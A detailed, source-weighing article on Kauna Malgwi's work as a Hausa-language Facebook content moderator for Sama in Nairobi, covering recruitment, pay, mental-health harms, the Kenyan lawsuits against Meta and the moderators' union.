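# Kauna Malgwi: from Nigeria to Facebook content moderation in Nairobi and labour organising

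## Nigerian background, education and recruitment by Sama

Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi is a Nigerian clinical psychologist and labour organiser who reviewed Hausa-language posts for Facebook in Nairobi, Kenya, from 2019 to 2023. Her contract was with Sama, an outsourcing firm. She drew international attention after suing Facebook over working conditions, according to her platform.coop biography, *Kauna Malgwi*. She chairs the Nigerian chapter of the Content Moderators Union. In 2024 TIME named her one of the 100 most influential people in artificial intelligence, and the BBC included her in its 100 Women, as The Guardian Nigeria reported in *Nigerians shine in BBC 100 Women list* (2024).

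Content moderators review what users post and decide whether it breaks a platform's rules and must be removed. Software does part of this work. People handle the posts that software cannot reliably judge because they are unusual or depend on context or local culture, according to *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of African moderators that Malgwi co-authored. TIME's profile *Kauna Malgwi* (2024) credits moderators like her with helping Meta, Facebook's parent company, train its AI systems to detect material similar to what they reviewed, which is why she was included in a list about AI.

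Platforms once moderated content with their own staff. They turned to contractors when they began seeking users in hundreds of markets and the volume of violent, hateful and pornographic posts outgrew their internal teams, according to Coda Story's *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023). Sarah T. Roberts, a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated in that report that hundreds of companies now sell moderation and employ more than 100,000 people. Paul Barrett of New York University suggested that platforms also outsource the work because technology executives "don't really want to touch it". Abdelkadir and colleagues say so much of the work went to Africa because of high unemployment among educated young people, widespread English, time zones that suit American and European business, and labour that costs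 less than in the Philippines.

The American entrepreneur Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as Samasource. She wanted to offer poor people dignified work instead of aid, and took the name from the Sanskrit for "equal", according to *Content moderation* by Gebrekidan (2024), a former Sama moderator. The company is based in San Francisco and was operating in Nairobi by 2015. It described itself as an "ethical AI" business and labelled data for Google, Microsoft and Walmart, Perrigo (2022) reported in the TIME investigation *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*. Sama moderated content for Facebook from 2019 until March 2023, when it switched entirely to labelling, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*.

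Facebook announced the Nairobi centre on 7 February 2019. It promised about 100 reviewers by the end of the year, working in languages that included Somali, Oromo, Swahili and Hausa, the main common language of northern Nigeria (*Facebook to Open Its First Content Review Centre in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Irish Tech News, 2019). Techweez (2019) reported that month that reviewers had to be proficient in the language they reviewed and understand its colloquialisms. Sama advertised across the continent for people willing to relocate. Malgwi spoke Hausa and was already living in Nairobi.

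### From Maiduguri to Nairobi

Malgwi grew up in Maiduguri, the capital of Borno State in north-eastern Nigeria. She had just started university in the north when Boko Haram, an Islamist group whose name means "western education is forbidden", began a major insurgency. The militants raided universities, kidnapped female students and planted roadside bombs. Malgwi told TIME that one bomb went off five minutes after her vehicle passed. The group especially targeted Christians, and Malgwi is a Christian. In 2012 she fled south with her mother and aunt to Abuja, the national capital.

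Malgwi had meant to become a medical doctor. In her essay *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, she writes that over time she grew more interested in how a mind adapts to hostile surroundings than in how a body heals, and she moved to clinical psychology. The essay gives no date for the change. She connects her interest in the subject with the flight from Maiduguri, which taught her to see trauma as "a force that reorganizes an individual's identity" and not just a single event. She wrote this account years later, as a psychologist and campaigner, so it calls for some caution.

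Before leaving Nigeria, Malgwi worked in a government office. In September 2018 she moved to Nairobi for a master's degree at United States International University Africa. She finished the degree and later went on to doctoral study. Her author's note to *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers* (2025) describes her as a registered clinical psychologist. TIME reports that she completed her education in Kenya "and in 2019 signed up" with Sama, suggesting that the degree came first, but according to both Malgwi and Coda Story, she was still in graduate school when she took the job. When Sama hired her, she was a student with bills to pay and not yet a qualified clinician, who might have been expected to ask about psychological risk.

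### The recruitment of early 2019

Malgwi gave her fullest account of the hiring in an interview about her years as a moderator. She said that around February 2019 someone contacted her about a job translating Hausa at an NGO. She applied, interviewed and got the job, which seemed like a good way to support herself during her degree. "NGO" was a loose but understandable description of Sama. In an announcement that same month, Facebook called the firm "a leading social enterprise", and a Sama programme director spoke of ending global poverty.

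The contract used the term "content moderation" and did not mention translation. Malgwi searched online for what a content moderator does and found no clear explanation. In the same weeks, Techweez reported that Facebook's reviewers look at disturbing or violent content. A search for the job title could easily have missed such coverage, because Facebook's announcement used the terms "reviewers" and "content review centre" and never "moderator". By her account, Malgwi also did not yet know that the client was Facebook.

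Trainers told her she would be reviewing Hausa content for accuracy. She and the other recruits worked out who the client was from an "F" logo in the office corridor, which staff told them not to photograph. Shortly afterwards, Sama asked them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that bars workers from revealing the client or the nature of the work. She told Coda Story that she found the agreement confusing but went ahead because she needed the money.

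The training examples were mild. Most were still images, blurred or in black and white, so any blood looked black and less real. The trainers explained how to handle images with blood and said they were rare, so Malgwi judged the job manageable. She did not grasp its full extent until about six weeks after she started, when Sama had opened the queues for violence and suicide.

Malgwi's account leaves unclear whether the contract came before training or partway through it. She places the trainers' description before the contract, but also says she researched the contract's wording before training showed her that the job went beyond translation. She would have had a chance to ask what the title meant before committing any time only if the contract came first.

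The published accounts also differ on what job she thought she was taking. The interview describes it as translation for an NGO, while TIME describes it as "a call center job for contractor Sama". Other recruits reported similar descriptions. Two moderators from different countries told Perrigo that they had answered agency advertisements for "call center agents", and moderators in the study by Abdelkadir and colleagues recalled job descriptions that used the terms "customer service" and "translation". A recruiter could have used one phrase and an advertisement the other, or a reporter could have attributed a colleague's wording to her. No published source resolves the discrepancy. It barely weakens her general complaint, because in both versions nobody offered her a job watching violent videos. It would matter more to a claim that a particular person misled her with particular words.

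### What she could have consented to

Informed consent, a standard from medicine and research ethics, requires that a person understand what she is agreeing to, including the risks, and be free to refuse. For a content moderation job, she needs to understand at least the job title, the actual tasks, and the disturbing material those tasks would expose her to. Much of the argument between Malgwi and Sama comes from failing to distinguish these three things.

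Malgwi had the job title in writing, which is the strongest point in Sama's favour. But the title was informative only to people who already knew what it meant, and in early 2019 some of Sama's recruits clearly did not. One was Daniel Motaung, a South African who joined the Nairobi office at about the same time and later sued Meta and Sama. According to his lawyers' press release, Nzili & Sumbi Advocates' *Whistle-blower sues Facebook and agent, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, for Human Trafficking* (2022), he was first told of a post as "Quality Analyst" and then, on 26 February 2019, received an offer as "Content Moderator". He told Perrigo that he thought the job consisted of removing false information. Malgwi similarly remembers hearing about checking content for accuracy. The resemblance gives both accounts some support, although the two were colleagues and spoke after the conflict with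 Sama had begun.

Abdelkadir and colleagues found that many moderators did not learn what their tasks would be until onboarding. This supports Malgwi's account only indirectly, because the people the study quotes on recruitment and training had all moderated for TikTok, which used other outsourcing firms, and Malgwi co-wrote the study. The study is good evidence of a practice in the African industry but weak evidence about Sama. Perrigo is a better source on Sama, having spoken to more than a dozen current and former employees, several of whom said that nobody had warned them about the nature of the job.

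Sama's case looks weakest on how far training exposed recruits to the material they would moderate. Former colleagues whom Gebrekidan interviewed remember the training much as Malgwi does. One called it "just the tip of the iceberg". Another, who joined in 2020, said the trainers told recruits what to expect only "slightly and in a very neglectful manner", and that the work started gently and became more graphic later. A gradual start can be defended as a way of letting people adjust, but it also means that recruits who use their first weeks to decide whether they can bear the work do so before seeing the most graphic material.

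Some moderators elsewhere received fuller warnings. Perrigo found that by 2022 many Facebook moderators in the United States and Europe who worked for Accenture, another contractor, had to sign a statement acknowledging that the job might give them post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Sama's moderators said they were not asked to sign one. Such a statement protects the employer at least as much as the worker, but recruits at least learn of the risk before their first shift. Malgwi would go further and require a psychiatric evaluation before hiring, because she thinks content moderation is the wrong job for anyone predisposed to mental health problems. She is sure that she and most of her colleagues would have failed it.

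Sama rejects the charge. "All team members understood the nature of the work before starting," a spokesperson told TIME, and in 2022 the company had already described itself as transparent during hiring, according to Nairobi Law Monthly. Whether the statement is true depends on what "nature" and "starting" mean. If it means that recruits knew before their first live post that they would be checking Facebook posts against rules, and that some posts would be bloody, Malgwi's own account comes close to supporting it, since by the end of training she knew the client and had seen some softened examples. A stronger reading is that every recruit knew before signing that the job meant regularly viewing killings and child abuse. For that to be true, Sama would have had to tell each of them in the advertisement, the interview or the offer letter. Because the statement covers "all team members", one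 recruit who answered a call-centre advertisement and was told nothing more before signing would disprove this reading.

For Malgwi's account to be true, whoever approached her must have described the job as something other than moderation, nobody at the interview can have corrected that description, and the trainers must have presented graphic material as rare. Former colleagues support her claim about the training, but she is the only source for the approach and the interview. Sama recruited partly through agencies, so the misdescription may have come from outside the company. In that case, Malgwi and Sama's spokesperson could both be speaking in good faith.

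Motaung's lawyers allege in their petition that Sama worded its vacancies to trick applicants, citing advertisements such as "Zulu Speaking Call Centre Agents (Based in Kenya)". Client confidentiality would not be a very convincing innocent explanation, since Facebook had named Samasource as its partner on 7 February 2019 and an advertisement can describe the work without naming the client. But misleading wording does not prove intent, and the petition sets out one side's allegations. The original message to Malgwi, her dated contract and the training slides would resolve most of the dispute. According to Nzili & Sumbi Advocates, Sama did not let employees keep copies of their contracts or non-disclosure agreements, which, if true, helps to explain why so much of the dispute rests on memory.

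Many of the recruits had moved countries for the job and could not afford to move again once they learned what it was. Abdelkadir and colleagues report the same of moderators across the industry. Motaung felt it was too late to turn back by the time he learned the truth in Kenya. Malgwi was freer to refuse the work. She had come to Nairobi for her degree, so if she had left Sama in the first weeks, she would have lost an income but still had her reason for being in the country.

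## Four years reviewing Facebook content

Malgwi stayed with Sama until the redundancies of 2023. She spent her working day reviewing tickets. Gebrekidan's glossary defines a ticket as one picture, video or piece of text awaiting review, and a queue as the line of tickets that Facebook's software feeds to a moderator. Some posts enter a queue because users report them. Others enter because Meta's software needs more input, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Meta prioritises posts that are spreading fast, probably break a rule and could lead to harm offline, according to another of its pages.

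The moderator opens a ticket, compares the content with Facebook's rules and decides whether it stays up. If it has to come down, she also marks which rule it breaks. Then the next ticket appears. A senior colleague called a quality analyst checks some of the decisions, and if they disagree, even if only about the reason for a removal, the moderator's accuracy score drops. Perrigo reported that Sama expected a score of at least 84%. According to Gebrekidan, moderators needed 90% to earn a quarterly bonus of $100 before tax.

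At first Malgwi's queue held only profile pictures that users had reported. She told the magazine Ding that moderators rushed to finish tickets in the first hour because the queue was empty afterwards. On some days nothing arrived and she napped. The number of tickets rose after about six weeks, when the violence and suicide queues opened. Queues for child abuse and hate speech followed.

An Amharic-language moderator who also started in 2019 told Gebrekidan that the job seemed easy at first because there was little graphic content. But Trevin Brownie, a South African whom Sama hired that year, remembers vomiting on his first day after watching a man kill himself in front of a child, the Financial Times reported in a 2023 article republished by the NZ Herald. The easy start some moderators had may not have been planned, since Sama had never moderated content before and could simply have been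 starting up.

### How a decision trains software

Meta uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. The rule that a reviewer marks is also useful, because it tells the software what kind of violation it is looking at, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. In outline, the process works like this:

1. A moderator removes a Hausa post and marks it as incitement to violence. The post and her label together form one training example. A post that she leaves up can serve as an example of acceptable content.
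2. Engineers gather many such examples and run a program that adjusts a model until its predictions closely match the reviewers' labels.
3. The model then estimates how likely each new post is to break a rule.
4. Software acts on the clear cases and sends doubtful ones to a moderator, whose decision becomes another example.

A moderator who only just met the 84% target would disagree with the quality analyst on about one checked post in six, and any wrong label that nobody corrected could train the model to repeat the mistake. Languages with few reviewers also produce few training examples. Gebrekidan counted roughly 20 moderators for a typical African language at Sama, and Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) still listed Hausa among the languages with moderation gaps. Meta told the Financial Times in 2023 that AI had detected 98%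 of the violent and graphic content it took down in the latest quarter, a figure that excludes any such content that stayed up.

### Speed and pay

In an essay for the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Why Cooperatives for Content Moderators and Tech Workers in Africa?*, Malgwi writes that Facebook's performance target was one item every 50 seconds, or 576 in eight hours. She also writes that moderators sometimes reviewed up to a thousand items a day, which would leave about 29 seconds for each over eight hours.

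Other evidence supports the 50-second figure well. Perrigo saw performance reviews that measured moderators against a target time, and employees told him the target was usually 50 seconds but ranged from 36 to 70 with workload and staffing. Moderators from several countries gave the Financial Times figures of 50 or 55 seconds. Even at 36 seconds each, an eight-hour day allows only 800 items. A thousand is still possible, because the target was an average and a simple picture takes a few seconds, but it must have been an exceptional day. Malgwi says she might see from 10 to 100 suicide videos in a day. At 50 seconds per item, 100 videos would be about a sixth of the day's 576 items, which is believable for someone working the suicide queue.

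Meta denies setting quotas. A Facebook vice-president wrote in 2018 that reviewers did not have to evaluate any set number of posts, and Meta told the Financial Times that they "aren't pressured to make hasty decisions". The denial of quotas could be literally true if Meta never specified a number of posts, but an average time per post over a fixed shift amounts to one, whoever chose it. One moderator told Perrigo that the pressure came from Sama's managers, who worried about what Facebook would think of slow times. Malgwi attributes the target to Facebook. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) reports that moderators in Kenya were still describing hourly quotas and accuracy scores tied to bonuses after Sama's contract ended.

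Malgwi writes that moderators in Kenya earned $1.50 an hour while those in Europe, the United States and elsewhere earned more than $20 for the same job. The Kenyan figure is accurate for the lowest-paid staff before March 2022. Payslips that Perrigo saw showed take-home pay of about $1.46 an hour for Kenyan employees and $2.20 for foreigners, whose salary included a relocation bonus. Malgwi was a foreigner but already lived in Nairobi when Sama hired her, so she may not have received the bonus. TIME reported that in March 2022 Sama raised every moderator's pay by 20,000 shillings ($176) a month, which brought the lowest rate to about $2.20 an hour. Sama later confirmed to Coda Story that pay ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax.

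Malgwi's figure for pay abroad is a little high as a starting wage. TIME put typical starting pay for Facebook's outsourced moderators in the United States at $18 an hour. She also appears to compare Kenyan pay after tax with American pay before tax. Sama's foreign hires earned about $2.70 an hour before tax on a 45-hour week, so the American rate was between six and seven times as high, not more than thirteen times as her figures imply.

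These hourly rates also depend on how many hours are counted. Sama (2022) says it capped the week at 37.4 hours, while the contracts TIME saw allowed 45. The two figures could describe the same week, since five nine-hour shifts come to 37.5 hours without the hour and a half of daily breaks that Sama says it required. Using the lower figure raises the rate from $1.46 an hour to about $1.76. However, TIME also saw emails from 2019 in which managers told staff to be on duty for the full 45 hours, not including breaks.

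Sama calls its wages fair because they were three times Kenya's minimum wage and twice a living wage. Its chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told the Financial Times that they were "meaningful wages", and the company compared them with the salaries of Kenyan paramedics and graduate-level teachers. Leila Janah, the founder, had argued in 2018 that much higher pay would distort local labour markets. These comparisons with other workers in Kenya do not contradict Malgwi's numbers, because she compares Sama's moderators with people doing the same work for the same platform. Sama's argument is a reasonable answer to the charge that it underpaid by local standards, but it does not explain why moderators in Nairobi should receive so little compensation for the same psychological risks.

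### The non-disclosure agreement

Malgwi writes that a few days after Sama hired her, the company put a small group of new workers in a room, handed out non-disclosure agreements and had them sign and return the papers within minutes. She remembers a clause under which she could face up to 20 years in jail for revealing that she worked for Facebook.

Other moderators support parts of this account. Daniel Motaung told Perrigo that he signed his agreement only after arriving in Kenya. In a separate lawsuit, a former worker says Sama gave him one to sign when he protested about the work, according to The Standard's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. The evidence for the 20-year clause is Malgwi's memory. Nobody can be imprisoned under a private contract alone, so the clause either relied on a criminal law or was an empty threat. She may also have combined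 a warning in the contract with something a manager said. Her behaviour at the time suggests that she took the threat seriously.

Malgwi told acquaintances that she was a translator or worked in customer service. Her mother knew only that she reviewed Hausa-language content, and urged her to keep going when Malgwi talked of leaving. When she began having panic attacks and could not sleep, she started therapy but told the therapists that she worked for an IT company. They asked whether she was homesick. Malgwi herself wrongly blamed other things, such as the strain of combining work with study and the change of weather. She connected her symptoms with her job only after colleagues developed similar ones and ambulances came to the office for people who had fainted.

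The most serious consequence of the agreement in her account is that it kept the people treating her from learning the most likely cause. It also kept moderators from comparing experiences with anyone outside the office. Gebrekidan hid the work from her mother, and Motaung said he could not explain to his family what had happened to him in Kenya.

Malgwi also makes a claim that no other published testimony supports. She says she repeatedly told Sama that her hospital needed to know what her job was, but the company refused to let her tell them and told her to switch to doctors it would assign. She kept her own doctors and withheld the truth from them. If her account is right, Sama applied the agreement even to what she told her doctors. Gonzalez has said that the agreements protected sensitive client data, but protecting that data would not require hiding the nature of the work from a doctor,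 who is already bound to secrecy. The moderators' lawyers say the agreements never prevented their clients from discussing working conditions. That may be legally correct, but a worker who had minutes to read the document and believed she could go to prison was unlikely to test it.

### Her criticisms of the job

Malgwi and many former colleagues complain that recruits were unprepared for the work. Sama replies that it trained recruiters to show examples of content from the first interview onwards. A South African moderator who joined in 2021 remembers brief, vague interviews in which recruiters talked about a "safe online environment" and gave generic answers to her questions, according to *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (Ranta, 2024), a collection of accounts by women who worked at Sama. Recruiters may not have followed their instructions, or may have shown samples too mild to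 show what the work involved.

She also objects that Facebook's rules had many grey areas and assumed that whatever applies in the West applies in Africa. Moderators argued about this at repeated meetings without result. She gives no example of a rule that failed in Hausa, which makes the criticism hard to judge. Gebrekidan confirms that a team in Dublin revised the rules and sent them to Nairobi, and that moderators met every two weeks to discuss disputed posts. But the unresolved quarrels Gebrekidan describes were between Ethiopians on opposite sides of a civil war, so they are weak evidence of Western bias. Meta says it employs native speakers because they understand local culture. Knowing the culture helps a reviewer recognise a local insult, but it does not let her change a rule that fits local life badly.

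Malgwi says Sama treated people unequally when they asked for relief. When she told her managers that she was suicidal and could not continue with a queue, they took her off it, she thinks because psychology was her field and they wanted no trouble. She says colleagues who made the same request were refused and told they did not know what they were talking about. Ranta's story supports the claim about refusals. Two months after moving to Nairobi, she lost her sister and begged for a different stream of content, but supervisors refused because the team needed the hours.

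In 2022 she asked for leave to recover from an operation. She says Sama granted none, that she went two months without salary, and that she returned to work after two weeks because she had used up her leave and had bills to pay. Two months without salary is hard to reconcile with a return after two weeks, although she also mentions a later spell at home in Nigeria. Her claim about leave resembles the case of Ranta, whose doctor advised 14 days of rest during a difficult pregnancy. Sama had Ranta working from home after three days. Sama says it provided health insurance from the first day and counselling around the clock.

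Malgwi believes the work harms women more than men. Every fainting case she knew of involved a woman, some colleagues had miscarriages, and most of the victims in the videos of stabbings and domestic violence were women. Gebrekidan reports one miscarriage on the production floor. But the men Gebrekidan interviewed describe panic attacks, addiction and damaged relationships, which a count of fainting cases would miss, and Ranta collected only women's stories. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that moderators suffer more when they identify with the victims. One mother told Gebrekidan that videos of child abuse made her imagine her own child, and Tigrayan moderators of both sexes watched footage of the war without knowing whether their families were alive. Women at Sama also had difficulties unrelated to the content. One told Ranta she had to work nights and leave her five-month-old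 son with a nanny she hardly knew.

### What she thinks would make it safe

Malgwi compares moderators with soldiers, who are trained for war, and doctors, who are trained to deal with blood. Besides the psychiatric evaluation before hiring, she wants preparation that resembles the real work and ongoing therapy that tracks how each person is coping and whether they need to stop.

Screening would protect some applicants, but if most of her colleagues would have failed, as she believes, a strict test would have left the office nearly empty. Applicants desperate for work would also have good reason to hide their history, and those who passed would still watch the same videos. Realistic preparation costs less and is easier to defend, since it also lets people decline the job before they depend on it.

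Sama says it already provided therapy, including individual sessions every two weeks with a licensed professional, group sessions at least twice a month and further appointments on request. But many moderators told Perrigo and Gebrekidan that they distrusted the counsellors, and some thought the counsellors were unqualified or reported to management. Sama says all of them held professional Kenyan qualifications. Licensing records could settle this, but even qualified counsellors would have lacked authority. A former Sama counsellor told Perrigo that managers had the final say on breaks and repeatedly refused them because of productivity. Malgwi's proposal would need to let a therapist take a moderator off a queue over a manager's objection, and the non-disclosure agreement would have to let moderators speak freely to clinicians outside the company.

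Her list in the interview includes no limit on how much disturbing material a person may view. Cori Crider of Foxglove, a legal group supporting the moderators, points out that police officers who investigate child abuse work under strict limits. A daily cap would reduce exposure even for moderators who, like Malgwi at first, do not notice that they are becoming ill. It would also require more reviewers for each language or slower decisions, which would cost Meta or its contractor money.

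## Redundancy, the case against Meta and union organising

Malgwi's job ended because Sama stopped doing content moderation, about a year after a former colleague, Daniel Motaung, made the company's working conditions public. In February 2022 Motaung told Perrigo about the pay and psychological harm at the Nairobi office, and about losing his job there. He had started a workers' group called the Alliance in 2019, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Workers at Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT to register first African content moderators* (2023). In May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama, accusing them of union-busting among other things. Sama replied that it had dismissed him lawfully.

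On 9 January 2023 Sama emailed its moderators an invitation to a meeting the next day. One of them, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, later swore that managers told the meeting Meta had refused to renew the contract. In the written notice, Sama instead said it had decided to concentrate on labelling images. Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court recorded both explanations and the terms Sama offered in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). The last working day would be 31 March. Sama would pay 15 days' salary for each year of service, one extra month's salary and any unused leave, and provide a one-way ticket home and a year of "wellness support". After four years, Malgwi could expect about three months' pay. The moderators say they would get the money only if they signed a promise not to disparage the company.

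About 260 moderators faced redundancy. They were the whole workforce of a hub that served some 500 million people in East and Southern Africa, according to Foxglove (2025), which works out at one moderator for nearly two million people.

The moderators call the redundancies retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit. Sama told TIME that ending the contract was a business decision unrelated to his allegations. The timing and the two different explanations give the moderators' claim some support. But the announcement came eight months after the lawsuit, and Sama would have had to give up a whole line of business to punish a few critics. The two accounts may also be compatible, since Sama could have made a business decision to drop the contract because the lawsuit and bad publicity had made it less attractive. Sama would then be wrong only in saying that the decision was unrelated to Motaung's allegations.

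The moderators also accuse Meta of telling its new contractor, the Luxembourg-based firm Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. They say some of them received rejections for that reason. Majorel replied that it alone set its recruitment criteria, according to Kenya's Court of Appeal in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). If the rejection messages contain what the moderators claim, they are stronger evidence of retaliation than the timing, because a wish to leave moderation could explain Sama's decision but not a ban on hiring its former staff. Meta continued to work with Sama. In April 2026, Sama announced another 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after a different Meta contract ended, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

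### The petition and the employer question

On 17 March 2023, two weeks before the last working day, 43 moderators petitioned the Employment and Labour Relations Court in Nairobi. Most of the others joined in April. The Court of Appeal numbered 184 petitioners, and other counts range from 183 to 186. The petitioners sued Sama, Majorel, and Meta's American and Irish companies. They want the court to declare the redundancies unjustified and the non-disclosure agreements invalid, reinstate the moderators, and award damages.

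Reports of the sum at stake differ widely. AP put it at $1.6 billion, or almost $9 million for each moderator. Nation's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* gave 25.9 billion shillings, roughly $200 million. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the petitioners wanted one million shillings each, which may be only part of the damages they claimed. AP's figure could come from a different lawsuit. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) describes a case about hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war in which the petitioners want a restitution fund of 1.6 billion.

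Motaung's suit is separate from the 2023 petition, although the same lawyers brought both and Sama tried to have the petition stopped as a duplicate. His suit concerns working conditions and his own dismissal. The petition also raises working conditions, but it arose from the redundancies, which happened after he sued.

Much of the petition depends on who employed the moderators. Kenya's Employment Act allows redundancy where an employee's services have become superfluous. If Sama was the only employer, the jobs disappeared when it stopped doing content moderation. If Meta was also an employer, the work still existed, and Meta had arranged for other people to do it at Majorel.

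Meta argues that the moderators' contracts were with Sama, that it had no part in recruiting them and that it cannot be bound by agreements it never signed. Sama agrees that it was the employer, describes Meta as a client and says its own managers tracked the work. Majorel's lawyer argued that a court has no reason to infer a hidden employment relationship when a company openly accepts that it is the employer.

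The moderators argue that Meta controlled their work. Yilma swore that Meta determined the training materials, the software, the standards, the number of moderators and their pay. In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya accepted most of this. He reasoned that Meta owned the work, provided the digital workspace, imposed the rules and measured performance with its own tools. Sama recruited and trained people, gave them an office and handled personnel matters. He concluded that Meta was the "primary or principal" employer and that Sama, as its agent, was also an employer.

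Meta wrote the rules and its software supplied the tickets, so its control over the content of the work is hard to dispute. But Sama's managers decided on shifts, leave and breaks, and Sama raised everyone's pay in March 2022, which seems to conflict with the judge's finding that Meta determined pay. Sama may have needed Meta's money or approval for the increase. The contract between the two companies would probably show whether it did, but Ongaya complained that they had not produced it. The employment papers are less clear than Meta suggests. By Ongaya's account, the initial terms he examined did not identify an employer, although a later extension named a Sama entity and a Sama director signed it.

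Meta could also be liable for psychological harm even if it was not the employer. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, relies on an earlier Kenyan decision that a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot escape liability when the work injures someone. Ongaya similarly distinguished an employer's duties from those of the workplace's owner, which fall under a separate safety law. The redundancy and reinstatement claims depend much more than the health claims on a finding that Meta employed the moderators.

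### The June 2023 ruling and the appeals

Ongaya's interim ruling was meant to protect the moderators until trial. He stopped the redundancies, extended contracts that were about to expire and barred Meta from replacing the moderators through Majorel unless they kept their jobs. He also ordered Meta and Sama to provide proper psychiatric care instead of "wellness counselling" and to sort out the immigration status of foreign staff.

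The orders had little of their intended effect. In August 2023 the parties entered mediation, which broke down on 16 October. Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time", according to Nothias. The moderators then asked the court to find Meta in contempt for not paying them, and to make it pay 10 million shillings a day. In December Justice Mathews Nduma refused, holding that Meta had used lawful measures throughout, according to JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023). That month Majorel made more than 200 of its own staff redundant. Its lawyer blamed the orders, which had stopped it from moderating for Meta.

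On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal issued two judgments. In one, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the judges rejected Meta's attempts to be removed from both Motaung's suit and the moderators' petition. Meta had argued that it was a foreign company that did no business in Kenya. The judges said that whether it did business there and who employed the moderators were disputed questions of fact that a trial would have to settle.

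In the other judgment, the same three judges set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety". They held that he had made a "grave error" by reaching final findings before anyone had tested the evidence, and that several of his temporary orders had the effect of permanent ones. They gave the order for psychiatric care as an example, because the moderators' illnesses and their causes were still in dispute. Sama's lawyer had told the judges that the moderators had produced only one medical report, for a case of insomnia. The judges took no position on whether Meta was the employer.

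Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, reported the lifting of the orders, but much other coverage focused on Meta's defeat over jurisdiction. TIME's profile of Malgwi, published two weeks before the judgments, correctly stated that a Kenyan court had ruled Meta the primary employer, but that is no longer the law. Nothias's 2026 overview still presents the finding without mentioning that the appeal removed it.

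Meta then tried to take the jurisdiction question to the Supreme Court and asked Nduma to suspend the petition in the meantime. Nation reported that he refused. In February 2026 the labour court postponed a ruling in two cases that former moderators had brought against Meta, further delaying a trial, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Kiana Monique Arendse, the petitioner after whom the case is named, said the long legal battle had made it harder for her to find work. The dispute over who was responsible for the moderators was still unresolved in November 2026, when the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, demanded compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, as Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

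### Malgwi's part in the case

Malgwi was almost certainly one of the petitioners. TIME refers to legal challenges "brought by Malgwi and her colleagues", and according to her platform.coop biography she sued Facebook. Losing her job would not by itself show this, since about 75 of the 260 moderators did not join the petition. The court's list of petitioners would confirm it.

The evidence that Malgwi was a witness is much weaker. According to her Wikipedia biography, she "testified against Meta Platforms as part of the Sama v Meta Platforms lawsuit". That title matches Sama's appeal, but the judges decided the appeal on lawyers' submissions without hearing witnesses. The petition had not reached trial by March 2026. She could have sworn a written statement, but the three main affidavits behind the 2023 application came from Arendse, Yilma and Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan. Gebrekidan's published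 account of the Nairobi office is therefore by a party to the case. Malgwi did testify about Facebook at the European Parliament, and biographers may have confused that testimony with the lawsuit.

### The union vote in Nairobi

On 1 May 2023, six weeks after the petition, moderators met at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi and voted to register a union. They worked for Sama and Majorel on Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and ChatGPT. A committee of six former employees had campaigned for the vote, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, and Foxglove helped organise the meeting. Most accounts put attendance at more than 150, but a Nation report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre gave 200.

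Malgwi spoke for the new union in its announcement. "We know our worth," she said. "Social media does not exist without us." The announcement described her as working at Sama, a month after her scheduled last day. A judge had temporarily frozen the redundancies in March, which helps explain the description.

By October the union had about 400 members, organisers told BusinessLIVE (*African content moderators push Big Tech on rights in union move*, 2023). Most were Kenyan, but others came from countries such as Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda. The Japan Times (2023) reported that some feared losing their jobs if their employers learned they were members. One organiser, James Oyange, believes Majorel refused to renew his contract that April because he had complained about pay and conditions. The chairman of the union's steering committee told Ding that employers who looked him up saw someone who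 "fights businesses", and that he had lost work as a result.

Secrecy makes it harder for a union to win recognition. Under Kenya's Labour Relations Act, an employer must recognise a union for collective bargaining once it represents a simple majority of the employees eligible to join, and members who hide their membership from their employer cannot easily be counted. Workers who had already lost their jobs could speak freely, but they no longer counted towards a majority.

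The organisers also had trouble with registration. Context's *Mental trauma* blamed "fear and red tape" for slow progress, and in October 2023 Oyange was still working to register the union with the labour department. Malgwi's biography for a fellowship that runs into 2027 still describes the union as "emerging". The moderators voted to form a union in 2023, but they may not have founded one with bargaining rights.

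The union's programme goes beyond pay. The steering committee's chairman wanted regular psychiatric check-ups, legal protection for digital workers and welfare plans for people who leave the job. He also wanted technology companies to open offices in Africa and employ moderators directly. The petitioners are asking a court to find that Meta was their employer. Direct employment would settle that question by agreement for future moderators, and it would remove the contractor to which Meta now attributes all the duties of an employer.

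### Testimony at the European Parliament

In February 2024 Malgwi testified at the European Parliament in Brussels. She told lawmakers that she still had insomnia, and that after watching videos of child abuse she felt paranoid when she saw men with small children. She also said she was proud of the work and thought she had probably saved lives by escalating terrorist content before attacks took place.

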